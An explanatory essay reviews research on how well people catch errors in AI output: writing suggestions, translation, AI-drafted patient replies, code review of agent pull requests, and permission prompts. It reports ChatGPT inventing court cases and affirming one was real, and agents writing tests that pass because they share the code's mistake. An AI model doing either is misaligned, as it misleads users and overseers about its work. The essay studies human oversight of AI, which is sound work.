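The researchers conjecture that a writer who gets one sentence at a time has to keep switching between composing and evaluating, with suggestions that don't reflect where the essay is going. They suggest that a paragraph gives her a structure she can adapt. Part of the case for short suggestions is that the writer's own plan helps her judge each sentence, but here judging the sentences may have disrupted the plan.

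The differences were small and varied with writing experience. People who didn't write regularly gained 0.53 points from paragraph suggestions. Regular writers gained only 0.07 from paragraph suggestions and lost 0.33 with sentence suggestions. Professional writers showed no significant change with either, but there were only about seven of them.

Both kinds of help had other drawbacks. On a 20-point scale, participants' sense of owning the essay fell by 3.7 points with sentences and 5.7 with paragraphs, and they were about two points less satisfied with the result in both cases. They also said the suggestions had influenced their opinion on the topic, by around five points with sentences and six with paragraphs. If the suggestions did steer people's opinions, people were only slightly less aware of it when the suggestions were shorter.

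The researchers again planted no errors. They counted only misspellings, and the number of misspelled words was about the same in all three conditions. Edits fell by 334 per essay with sentence suggestions and by 795 with paragraph suggestions. People who type less have less of their own typing to correct, so the larger drop doesn't show that they checked the paragraphs less.

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) studied suggested phrases of up to four words. Each of the 156 participants wrote four emails, with zero, one, three or six phrases suggested at a time as they typed. The phrases came from a version of GPT-2, an older model than GPT-3, that the researchers had trained further on business email.

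People tended to choose the longer phrases, whereas one might expect them to choose shorter ones if they were warier of longer text. Each additional character raised a phrase's chance of being chosen by about 2% of its previous value in the menus of three, and by about 1.3% in the menus of six. This doesn't necessarily mean that people were careless with longer phrases, which save more typing and are more likely to be meaningful. The phrases also varied very little in length, so a preference for four words over two isn't evidence of how people would treat 400.

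The selection times are more useful. When offered one phrase, people who accepted it took an average of 2.4 seconds, more than twice as long as it takes to read its four words, which supports the claim that people read a short suggestion when it arrives alone. When offered six phrases, they took 5.5 seconds, slightly less than the time needed to read all 24 words. They also accepted a phrase from more of the menus (19%, compared with 10% when there was only one phrase) and changed fewer of the phrases they accepted (18%, compared with 26%).

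Writers shown six suggestions at once thus accepted more, edited less and spent less time per word. Buschek and colleagues interpret this as people finding the phrase they wanted, which is reasonable when the task is wishing a colleague a happy birthday. The same behaviour would be more worrying if the phrases contained facts, because a writer choosing among five versions of a sentence is judging which one sounds best. If all five give the same wrong date, choosing carefully among them won't correct it.

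People can read a phrase without checking whether it is correct. In two and a half seconds, they can see that "on Thursday at 3" fits the sentence, but they don't have time to confirm the day and time in a calendar.

### Separate decisions, with and without reasons

Short suggestions and separate decisions usually come together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The experiment by Tao and colleagues varied only the decisions, by changing how students had to respond. Every student saw eight suggestions on one screen, half of them flawed.

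In the batch condition, which copies how commercial chat assistants work, 62 students first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions. Another 65 had to accept or reject each suggestion separately. A third group of 64 had to do the same and write a brief reason for each decision.

The researchers expected students to be less likely to accept every suggestion if they decided on each one separately, but they found almost no difference. Of the students who made separate decisions, 20 out of 65 (30.8%) clicked "accept" for all eight suggestions, compared with 20 out of 62 (32.3%) in the batch condition, where one click accepted them all.

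This evidence is weaker than it looks. A configuration fault prevented students in the batch condition who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the researchers used only the batch students' initial choice, as a descriptive baseline. We therefore don't know how many flawed suggestions these students would have accepted, and can't compare catch rates. The groups are also small enough that the true difference in wholesale acceptance could be around 15 percentage points in either direction. Separate decisions could still have some effect, but nearly a third of the students who made them accepted everything.

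Those students took a median of 53 seconds to make all eight decisions, or less than seven seconds per suggestion. The other students who made separate decisions took a median of two minutes, or 15 seconds per suggestion, which is still not long enough to look up an unfamiliar theory and its references.

Having to give reasons made much more difference:

| | Accept or reject | Accept or reject, with a reason |
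|---|---|---|
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed share of what they accepted | 44.5% | 32.3% |

The last row comes from the formula for the share of accepted text that is flawed. That share was 50% before review. Review with reasons reduced the odds of an accepted suggestion being flawed by slightly more than half, while clicking alone reduced them by a fifth.

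Some of the improvement must have come from the drop in wholesale acceptance, but not all of it. Working back from the averages, students who didn't accept everything accepted about 49% of flawed suggestions when they only had to click and about 30% when they had to give reasons. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose from roughly 73% to 83%. This comparison is rough because the two groups don't contain the same kinds of student, but it suggests that requiring reasons also helped students who were already selective.

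Tao and colleagues planted so many flaws that they consider only the comparison between conditions meaningful. If each group's acceptance rates stayed the same when only 5% of suggestions were flawed, asking for reasons would lower the flawed share of accepted text from about 4.1% to 2.4%.

It isn't clear why giving reasons helped. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who gave reasons took a median of almost five minutes, compared with two minutes for those who only clicked. Part of the extra time was typing, but spending longer with the suggestions may also have helped, in which case a forced delay might work as well as a written reason. Being asked for a reason could also have hinted that something was wrong. The researchers doubt that suspicion explains the whole result, since suspicious students should have rejected more of the sound suggestions too, and they didn't. To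 separate the effect of thinking from that of time, the researchers propose adding a group that writes something equally long without evaluating the suggestion.

The students' reasons give some cause for caution about the 41%. Of those who rejected the theory with fictitious references, only 14 said that anything in it was factually wrong. Twenty-four objected that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. These 18 rejected the theory without recognising that it was fabricated, and many of them might well have accepted it if it had supported their argument.

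Students did better when the flaw was visible in the suggestion itself. Another suggestion drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and most of the students who rejected it correctly identified the mistake. They needed only some understanding of statistics to see it, but they had to know the literature or look it up to spot the fictitious references. A few looked it up, and one reported that the theory couldn't be verified and that even the journal's name sounded made up.

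Others gave reasons as a formality. Some correctly rejected every flawed suggestion but wrote "Not really necessary" each time, so their decisions could have come from a general reluctance to make changes. Most of those who accepted flawed suggestions gave vague endorsements or general rules, such as that extra evidence is always good to have.

This supports the view that the reviewer matters more than how the text is divided into suggestions. The suggestions were equally long in both groups, and students decided on each one separately. Catch rates improved when students had to think about their decisions, but the improvement relied mostly on what they already knew. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring reasons will mainly help students who are already well prepared. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they hadn't measured students' knowledge beforehand.

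The result is also limited by its setting, an ungraded exercise in one course, completed in a single session. A student who has to justify eight decisions once may be more willing to think about them than an employee who has to justify 80 every day. The researchers also didn't check whether the revised proposals were better.

### Translators reviewing one segment at a time

Translators have worked with short, separate suggestions for decades. Their software divides a document into segments, usually sentences, and displays the original beside the translation. Translators can therefore check each suggestion against independent evidence already on the screen, whereas students given an invented reference had to find such evidence themselves.

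In *Automatic Correction of Human Translations*, Lin, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) asked nine professional translators to each review 74 German sentences from marketing material for the sportswear company ASICS. People had written the translations, and a model suggested corrections to most of them. For a random half of the sentences, the reviewers saw any suggestions and had to accept or reject each one before making other changes.

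The translators accepted 79% of the suggestions. A tenth translator then ranked the nine finished versions of each sentence. Versions reviewed with suggestions had a median rank of first, compared with second for those reviewed without them. Small suggestions therefore led to better text for these professionals, who could see the original.

It is harder to say whether the translators rejected the right suggestions. On the full set of ASICS test sentences, 57% of the model's edits exactly matched a human reviewer's. The gap between 57% and 79% doesn't show how many bad edits the translators accepted, because two different corrections can both be good and the 74 sentences were only a selection from the test set.

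Declining a suggestion took one click but came with a lot of extra work, which casts doubt on the claim that rejecting a short suggestion takes almost no effort. Reviewers spent a median of 328 milliseconds per character on sentences where they accepted the suggestion and 841 where they declined it, or about 33 and 84 seconds for a sentence of 100 characters. Without any suggestion, they would have spent about 36 seconds on a sentence of that length.

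The bad suggestions may not have caused the delay, since the declined suggestions may have appeared on harder sentences, and the times include any retyping that followed. Lin and colleagues think that incorrect suggestions distracted the reviewers and slowed them down, and the reviewers' comments support this. One said that after seeing several wrong suggestions, it took longer to decide whether each new one was right. The same reviewer still had to read the entire sentence for errors that the model had missed. Overall, the suggestions reduced typing but didn't save time.

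To reject a suggestion, a person has to do at least three things, which are to decide, click and replace the refused text. Shorter suggestions are easier to replace. They may also be easier to judge if everything needed is on the screen, but a translator may still have to check the client's style guide before judging a two-word correction to a product name.

Translation researcher Lynne Bowker tested short suggestions with planted errors in a 2005 pilot study of translation memories, which are databases that offer an earlier translation when a similar sentence comes up again. One group of student translators worked without a memory, another used an ordinary one, and a third used one with the planted errors. Moorkens (2011) reports that the students, who were working under time pressure, were not critical enough of the faulty memory's suggestions.

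The conditions strongly favoured short suggestions, because the students had training in the task, handled one segment at a time and could compare each proposal with the original. They still let errors through. However, they were beginners, and Bowker didn't give anyone the same errors in a complete translation, where the students might have missed even more.

### The comparison that would settle it

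A fair comparison would give reviewers of short pieces and reviewers of full drafts the same errors to find, and none of these experiments did that. Fu and colleagues and Dhillon and colleagues varied the length but didn't plant errors, while Bowker did plant errors but kept the length the same. Tao and colleagues might at least have shown whether reviewers catch more errors when they decide on each item separately than when they make a single decision about the same list, but the configuration fault prevented that comparison.

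Theirs is also the only one of these writing experiments to use a fairly recent model, GPT-4.1. The others used GPT-2 or GPT-3, and some of the weaknesses of short suggestions in those experiments came from the design of the tools. Software that gives the model the whole letter before it suggests a sentence should produce more relevant suggestions. People would probably accept more of them, but whether they would check them more or less carefully is unknown.

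Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) ran a partial test in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*. They hired ten professional translators to evaluate Korean translations of English news, social media posts and fiction, most of them produced by systems from a 2025 competition. The translators marked errors in each segment and scored it out of 100, sometimes seeing the segment alone and sometimes within its whole document.

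The professionals marked about 2.3 errors per segment whether they saw the segments in isolation or in documents, and the average scores were almost the same (85.6 and 86.1, respectively). Because they had to mark and score every segment in both conditions, this is evidence that a long text doesn't make reviewers overlook more errors when they have to judge each part of it. It doesn't show whether someone who receives a full draft would judge each part without being required to.

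The same experiment also showed a weakness in judging text piece by piece. Kim and colleagues assembled some documents from segments by different systems, which made the wording inconsistent. When three raters saw a passage from these mixed documents beside a consistent one, they correctly identified the consistent one as the work of a single translator in 87% of trials. Yet the translators who scored the mixed documents segment by segment gave them an average of 86.9, slightly higher than the coherent ones. Readers could see the inconsistency when asked about it, but the scoring form covered only segments and had no place to record a fault in the document as a whole. A writing tool that only lets users accept or reject individual sentences would have the same limitation.

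## What reviewers miss in full drafts and whole code changes

Someone who receives a complete draft can at least see whether its parts fit together. The objection to full drafts is that a long, fluent text tempts her to approve it without checking. The volunteers in the experiment by Fu and colleagues sent about a quarter of their whole-reply drafts unchanged, but they faced no consequences if a reply was wrong. Doctors and professional programmers are a better test because they know their subject and can get into trouble for mistakes. Many of them now review machine-written drafts as part of the job.

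### Draft replies to patients

Most American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online patient portal, and some have added a language model that drafts the replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the draft appears below the patient's message and the clinician either edits it or writes a reply from scratch.

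Biro and colleagues (2025), writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested how primary care doctors handle such drafts in a simulation where some contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, most physicians did not correct the flawed drafts, and on average they missed two thirds of the errors.

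That is a catch rate of about one third. A clinician has to answer every message, so she can't just discard a bad draft. If 10 of every 100 drafts were flawed and clinicians used all 100, fixing a third of the flawed ones would still leave six or seven flawed replies.

In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, the students who only accepted or rejected short suggestions caught 35% of the flawed ones, almost the same share. Length may still make a difference, because the doctors knew far more about their subject than the students did about theirs, and this could have made up for any harm from judging a whole reply at once. The errors were also of different kinds.

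Clinicians appear much less willing to accept AI drafts in live use. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, several of them pilots in working clinics. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one pilot and 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that included nurses, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing.

The drafts didn't reliably save time either. In the pilot with 20% use, clinicians spent as long reading and writing as before, although they reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. In another pilot, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 366 studies of messages between patients and clinicians. The 35 on AI-drafted replies showed the same low use,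 near-universal need for editing and inconsistent time savings. In an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, led by researchers at Dartmouth, drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing work (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026).

Clinicians reject or rewrite most drafts, yet doctors in a simulation missed most of the errors. Both can be true because a clinician may ignore a draft for many reasons unrelated to checking it, such as disliking its tone or finding it quicker to type "Yes, that's fine" than to read three paragraphs. Ignoring most drafts therefore doesn't show whether she would notice a wrong dose in one she likes.

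Using few drafts does limit the damage. Hu and colleagues describe a simulation in oncology in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose 70 of 1,000 drafts were this dangerous and clinicians missed the problem in two thirds of them. About 47 dangerous replies would go out if clinicians used every draft, and about nine if they used 20% of the drafts, chosen without regard to safety. They would probably discard a larger share of the dangerous drafts than of the safe ones, which would lower the number further. But this protection comes from clinicians writing their own replies, and it would shrink if they stopped doing so because the drafts had improved.

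Frequent editing is also weaker evidence of checking than it seems, because a doctor can correct a date and soften a sentence but still leave out a warning the patient needed. In examples from one pilot, doctors kept the pleasantries in a draft and changed the substance, as one would hope. But the pilots measured use, editing, length and time, not the share of flawed drafts that clinicians corrected.

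Most of these studies used GPT-4, so the drafts that clinicians ignored were worse than those a 2026 model should produce. Better prompts led doctors to accept more drafts in one pilot, but in another they reduced complaints without raising use.

### Court filings with invented cases

The best-known failures of full review come from law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers in New York filed a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research, and a colleague signed the filing. The colleague told the court he had read it for style and flow but had not looked up any of the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

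The lawyer who signed the filing had read all of it but had not looked up the cases it cited. His signature was supposed to mean that a qualified person stood behind the text. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT's answer was yes.

A case like this shows that professional review can fail completely, even when the reviewer has a legal duty to check. We can't work out a failure rate from it, because nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers found and deleted from drafts, or how many were filed without the other side noticing. The rate also depends on how many filings used AI, since a hundred known failures would be much more alarming among a thousand such filings than among a million.

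The case also shows little about the effect of length. A single suggested sentence containing an invented decision would have looked just as convincing, and he would have needed the same search to expose it.

### How programmers decide that they have checked enough

Programmers propose changes to a project's code in pull requests. Somebody usually reads a pull request before anyone merges it. AI agents can now write entire pull requests, along with the tests and a description of the changes.

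Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. Each person answered the same questions about both kinds, including what most often convinces them they have checked a change enough to approve it.

| | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covering the risky behaviour are enough | 41.0% | 23.8% |
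| Being able to reason through all critical cases is enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation is enough | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| If part remains uncertain: approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If part remains uncertain: block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

When a change contains complicated logic, 65% of the respondents said they run or inspect tests if AI wrote it, compared with 52% if a person did. But they were less willing to rely on tests alone when AI wrote the change.

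Their reluctance makes sense if the agent wrote the tests as well. Suppose a shop asks an agent for code that refunds the price of an item but not the delivery charge. If the agent misreads the request, it may write code that refunds both, then write a test that expects both. The test passes because it contains the same mistake. A reviewer who relies on that test has no independent evidence that customers will get the right amount.

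One respondent said, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned that the agent lacked context about the project, such as undocumented rules or existing components. About 29% described code that looked right but was wrong, and 16% complained of weak or misleading tests and explanations.

A reviewer can also ask a human author why the code was written that way. About half the respondents said they sometimes trust a human author's reasoning when they check difficult logic, but only 15% said they trust AI output if the tests pass. One of the main complaints in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study of practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads, is that the code's intent is lost, so reviewers have to work out what it was meant to do before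 they can judge whether it does it. Practitioners also wrote that polished code made reviewers less wary, and that suspicious reviewers read more slowly and caught more.

All of this evidence comes from programmers' own accounts of what they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues that tested behaviour by asking 385 developers whether to accept a revision to some code. Telling them that AI had written the revision had no statistically supported effect, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that professionals are more likely to accept incorrect outputs when they are larger, although complexity is not the same as length. For example, a three-line change to a payment system can be harder to judge than 300 lines of new menu text.

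### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits and gave the researchers its records, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

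| | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that someone merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its level in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI use. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of 1.46 times. Developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools, so the exact size of AI's effect remains uncertain.

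The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests across the company grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many changes to review, and larger ones.

For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were about 310 later ones. Applying the percentages to that growth suggests that human reviewers as a group commented on about 65 pull requests, up from 39, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer's commented reviews stayed at around three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

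A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say, especially if the change is good. But if her comments stop just as her workload doubles, she is probably reading less closely.

#### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas one would expect them to rise if weaker review had let a lot of broken code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository over the next week or two.

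These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If one in ten merged changes had started to crash the product, engineers would have undone many of them, and the researchers would have seen those reversals.

A slower decline could leave the revert rate flat, because a flaw leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Suppose 4% of merged changes are seriously flawed and the company reverts half of them, giving a revert rate of 2%. If the flawed share doubles to 8% but the company reverts only a quarter, the rate is still 2%. Engineers might revert a smaller share because they write a fix instead, or because few of them have read the code and nobody can tell which change caused the problem.

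The company's revert rate fell even though it had more reverts, because reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

The company therefore can't tell from flat reverts whether it lost anything by cutting human review. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, people may never have caught much, or the damage may appear only two years later, when someone has to change code that nobody understands. He et al. themselves warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because more lenient review can make a change easier to merge.

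### Why the studies disagree

Other research seems to contradict the idea that human review is declining. Agarwal and colleagues found that in public GitHub projects, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the rate for human-written pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. However, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience.

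Some of these findings are compatible, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a review took place and *Habituation at the Gate* measured what reviewers decided. A project can ensure that someone reviews every change even as its reviewers become easier to satisfy.

Deciding who counts as a reviewer is a harder problem. When a developer tells an agent what to build, reads the result and merges it, the agent may appear in the records as the author and the developer as the reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes receive independent review more often than human-written ones if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if she counts as an author checking her own work. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, nobody other than the developer directing the agent examined the change.

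The number of people who have read a code change seems a better measure of quality control than whether the change was reviewed. A human-written change normally has an author who understands it, and a review adds a second person. If an agent wrote the change, the developer who requested it may be the only person who has read it. Counting her as a reviewer puts both changes in the statistics as reviewed, although the agent's change has had one fewer reader.

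Prolific contributors can also distort the averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points below the rate for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of by pull request. This suggests that a few people who submit many AI-written changes account for the gap, and that most contributors' changes are reviewed about as often whether or not AI wrote them.

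Researchers who compare AI-written with human-written changes from the same month can miss a decline that affects both. In that study, human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request. The rate for human-written changes fell to match the rate for AI-written ones, at about half the level of early 2024. Someone who looked only at the final months would find no difference and might conclude that AI had left review unchanged.

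At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of all pull requests with any human comment fell by almost half. Over the same period, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Taken alone, these two differences look like extra scrutiny.

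Bots also wrote about half of all the comments in that company's records. A researcher who didn't separate these from human comments could report a sharp rise in review during the months when people were reviewing less.

Findings about acceptance also conflict. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which agents' pull requests are less likely to be accepted than human ones, and another in which pull requests by Claude and Codex are more likely to be accepted. The studies differ in agents, tasks and sizes of change, so there may be no single answer.

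### Errors that show only in the whole text

A person who reads a whole draft can find some errors that she would miss if she judged it in pieces, however carefully. Contradictions are the clearest example. A report with 40 claims contains 780 pairs of claims that might conflict (40 × 39 / 2). If she approves it in 20 pieces of two claims each, only 20 of those pairs fall inside a single piece. To catch a conflict in one of the other 760, she has to remember an earlier piece while deciding on a later one, whereas with the whole report in front of her she can look back.

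The same thing happens in code. One file may save the time of a patient's appointment in London time while another reads it as New York time. Either choice could be fine on its own, so a programmer who approves the files on different days may find nothing wrong, but together they will make patients arrive five hours late.

Missing content is harder to find. Suppose a patient writes that her new tablets make her dizzy and asks whether she can take them at night. A draft reply might correctly explain how to take them at night but never mention the dizziness. A reviewer could approve every sentence and still miss the gap unless they compare the whole reply with the whole message. If the dizziness matters because of another drug, the reviewer will also need the patient's record.

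Wrong emphasis gets the least attention of these faults, probably because every sentence can be true. For example, a patient might report sudden swelling in one leg after an operation, and the draft reply might have three accurate paragraphs about normal healing, with the advice to seek care today in the last line. A doctor who considered what the patient would do after reading the reply would move that line to the top, but checking it sentence by sentence gives the doctor no reason to object.

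The patient-message studies suggest that this worry is plausible. In the oncology simulation that Hu and colleagues describe, AI drafts offered more education and less direct action than doctors' own replies. In another simulation, AI drafts were about three times as long as clinicians' replies. Some doctors in a live pilot complained that the drafts focused too much on arranging visits.

Even a full reading covers only the text the reviewer has been given. A programmer surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said that AI tends to duplicate existing code, which is hard to spot when the reviewer sees only the files that changed. The reviewer could read every line of the change and still not know that a function elsewhere in the project already does the same job. Similarly, a missing fact about a patient may be in last year's notes.

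The doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed most of the flawed drafts, even though they had complete replies to read and some of the flaws were omissions, which a full reading is supposed to expose.

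## Whether attention survives many small approvals

If doctors miss most of the errors in complete replies, showing them one sentence at a time might help, but it also gives them many more decisions to make. Someone who reviews ten 600-word reports a week makes ten decisions if she reviews each report whole, and 400 if she reviews them in 15-word suggestions. The main objection to short units is that so many small approvals can become reflexive.

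### Why people stop noticing

Attention can fail in several ways that people often call fatigue. Repetition causes habituation, which means paying less attention to a familiar prompt. Vigilance declines with time spent watching, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit refers to this decline. In the classic vigilance experiments, people watched for brief signals, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one.

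Most suggestions stay on the screen until the person acts, just as screening images remain visible until the expert moves on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Even then, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

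Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to professionals at work by slipping 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, but the researchers spread all 100 over nine months, so only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read had cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours.

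| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

Radiologists had missed 15 cancers at work. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible to someone who expected to find them.

If a cancer counts as a flaw and a report of "normal" as an acceptance, review multiplied the odds of a flaw in an accepted case by about 0.16 in the test session (0.12/0.73) and by about 0.38 at work (0.30/0.80). Review at work therefore left more than twice as much of the original odds. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, and the difference in false alarms could be chance. But the radiologists missed more cancers when they thought they were reading real patients' images, which,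 as Evans and colleagues point out, should have made them more motivated.

Other studies have found the same effect in different jobs. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards among the people affected. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, 116 forensic science trainees were no less susceptible than novices. Their task, comparing two fingerprints, is more like checking a sentence against its source than looking for a knife in a suitcase. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, rarity didn't increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

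Players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A particular kind of error in AI suggestions can be that rare even if errors in general are not. For example, a writer might reject one suggestion in five because it sounds wrong, yet come across an invented reference only once in a thousand.

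Researchers disagree about why rarity has this effect. The older explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they hardly ever see. Evans and colleagues think this is usually sensible, since someone who thinks she has seen a flying saucer is probably mistaken. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead point to mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people each search 1,420 times for a T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or half of the searches. After a quarter of the searches, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare, though the researchers think rarity probably also has a smaller effect of its own.

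Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. Students who knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven students seems to have made the miss rate slightly worse, because when each member is more likely than not to miss something, the majority usually will too. Letting any one reviewer block approval would catch more errors but also reject more sound text.

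If rarity has a similar effect on people reviewing text, dividing the text could itself reduce the catch rate. In the earlier example of a 40-claim report, 87% of full drafts contain an error but only 10% of two-claim pieces do, so someone reviewing pieces learns that there is usually nothing to find. It is unclear whether reviewers respond to the share of pieces with errors or the share of claims with errors. If they respond to the share of claims, dividing the text would not reduce the catch rate in this way.

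### Drug alerts that doctors override

Medicine has had this problem with software warnings for at least two decades. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the system may warn her about an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and she can override the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

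Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. They accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts, and the typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders.

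Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. If that relationship held over a wider range, a clinician with five reminders per visit would accept about a third as large a share as one with two (0.7³ = 0.34). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits had no clear effect.

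These results support the objection to short units, but not the idea that people simply become numb to a familiar prompt. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders from their introduction, and acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients who came in late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. The researchers think clinicians were struggling to pick out the useful prompts from the useless ones. However, six reminders isn't many, and the paper cites a trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

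Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year. This may have been habit, or a sound judgement that still applied. A doctor may know, for example, that her patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. The records don't show how many overrides were mistakes. To tell habit from judgement, researchers need to know which alerts clinicians should have followed.

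### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran an experiment using permission prompts with a known right answer. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before each action, such as running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

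Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The decline is harder to interpret because each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor chose at random when the command appeared, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve them from the start. Still, both habituation and declining vigilance would produce a falling refusal rate. The decline also agrees with *Habituation at the Gate*, where reviewers of agents' code approved more as they gained experience.

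The published result includes the share of dangerous commands that testers caught, but not the share of safe commands they rejected. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, the same rate at which Claude Code users reject all permission requests in ordinary use, their review reduced the odds that an approved command was dangerous by about 11% overall, but by only about 2% after 50 prompts (0.95/0.97 = 0.98).

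There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to other situations:

- Anthropic used the result to justify a product change, making a mode that no longer asks people to approve each action the default on several plans.
- The testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone who has nothing to lose in a test environment may approve a command that she would refuse on her own computer.
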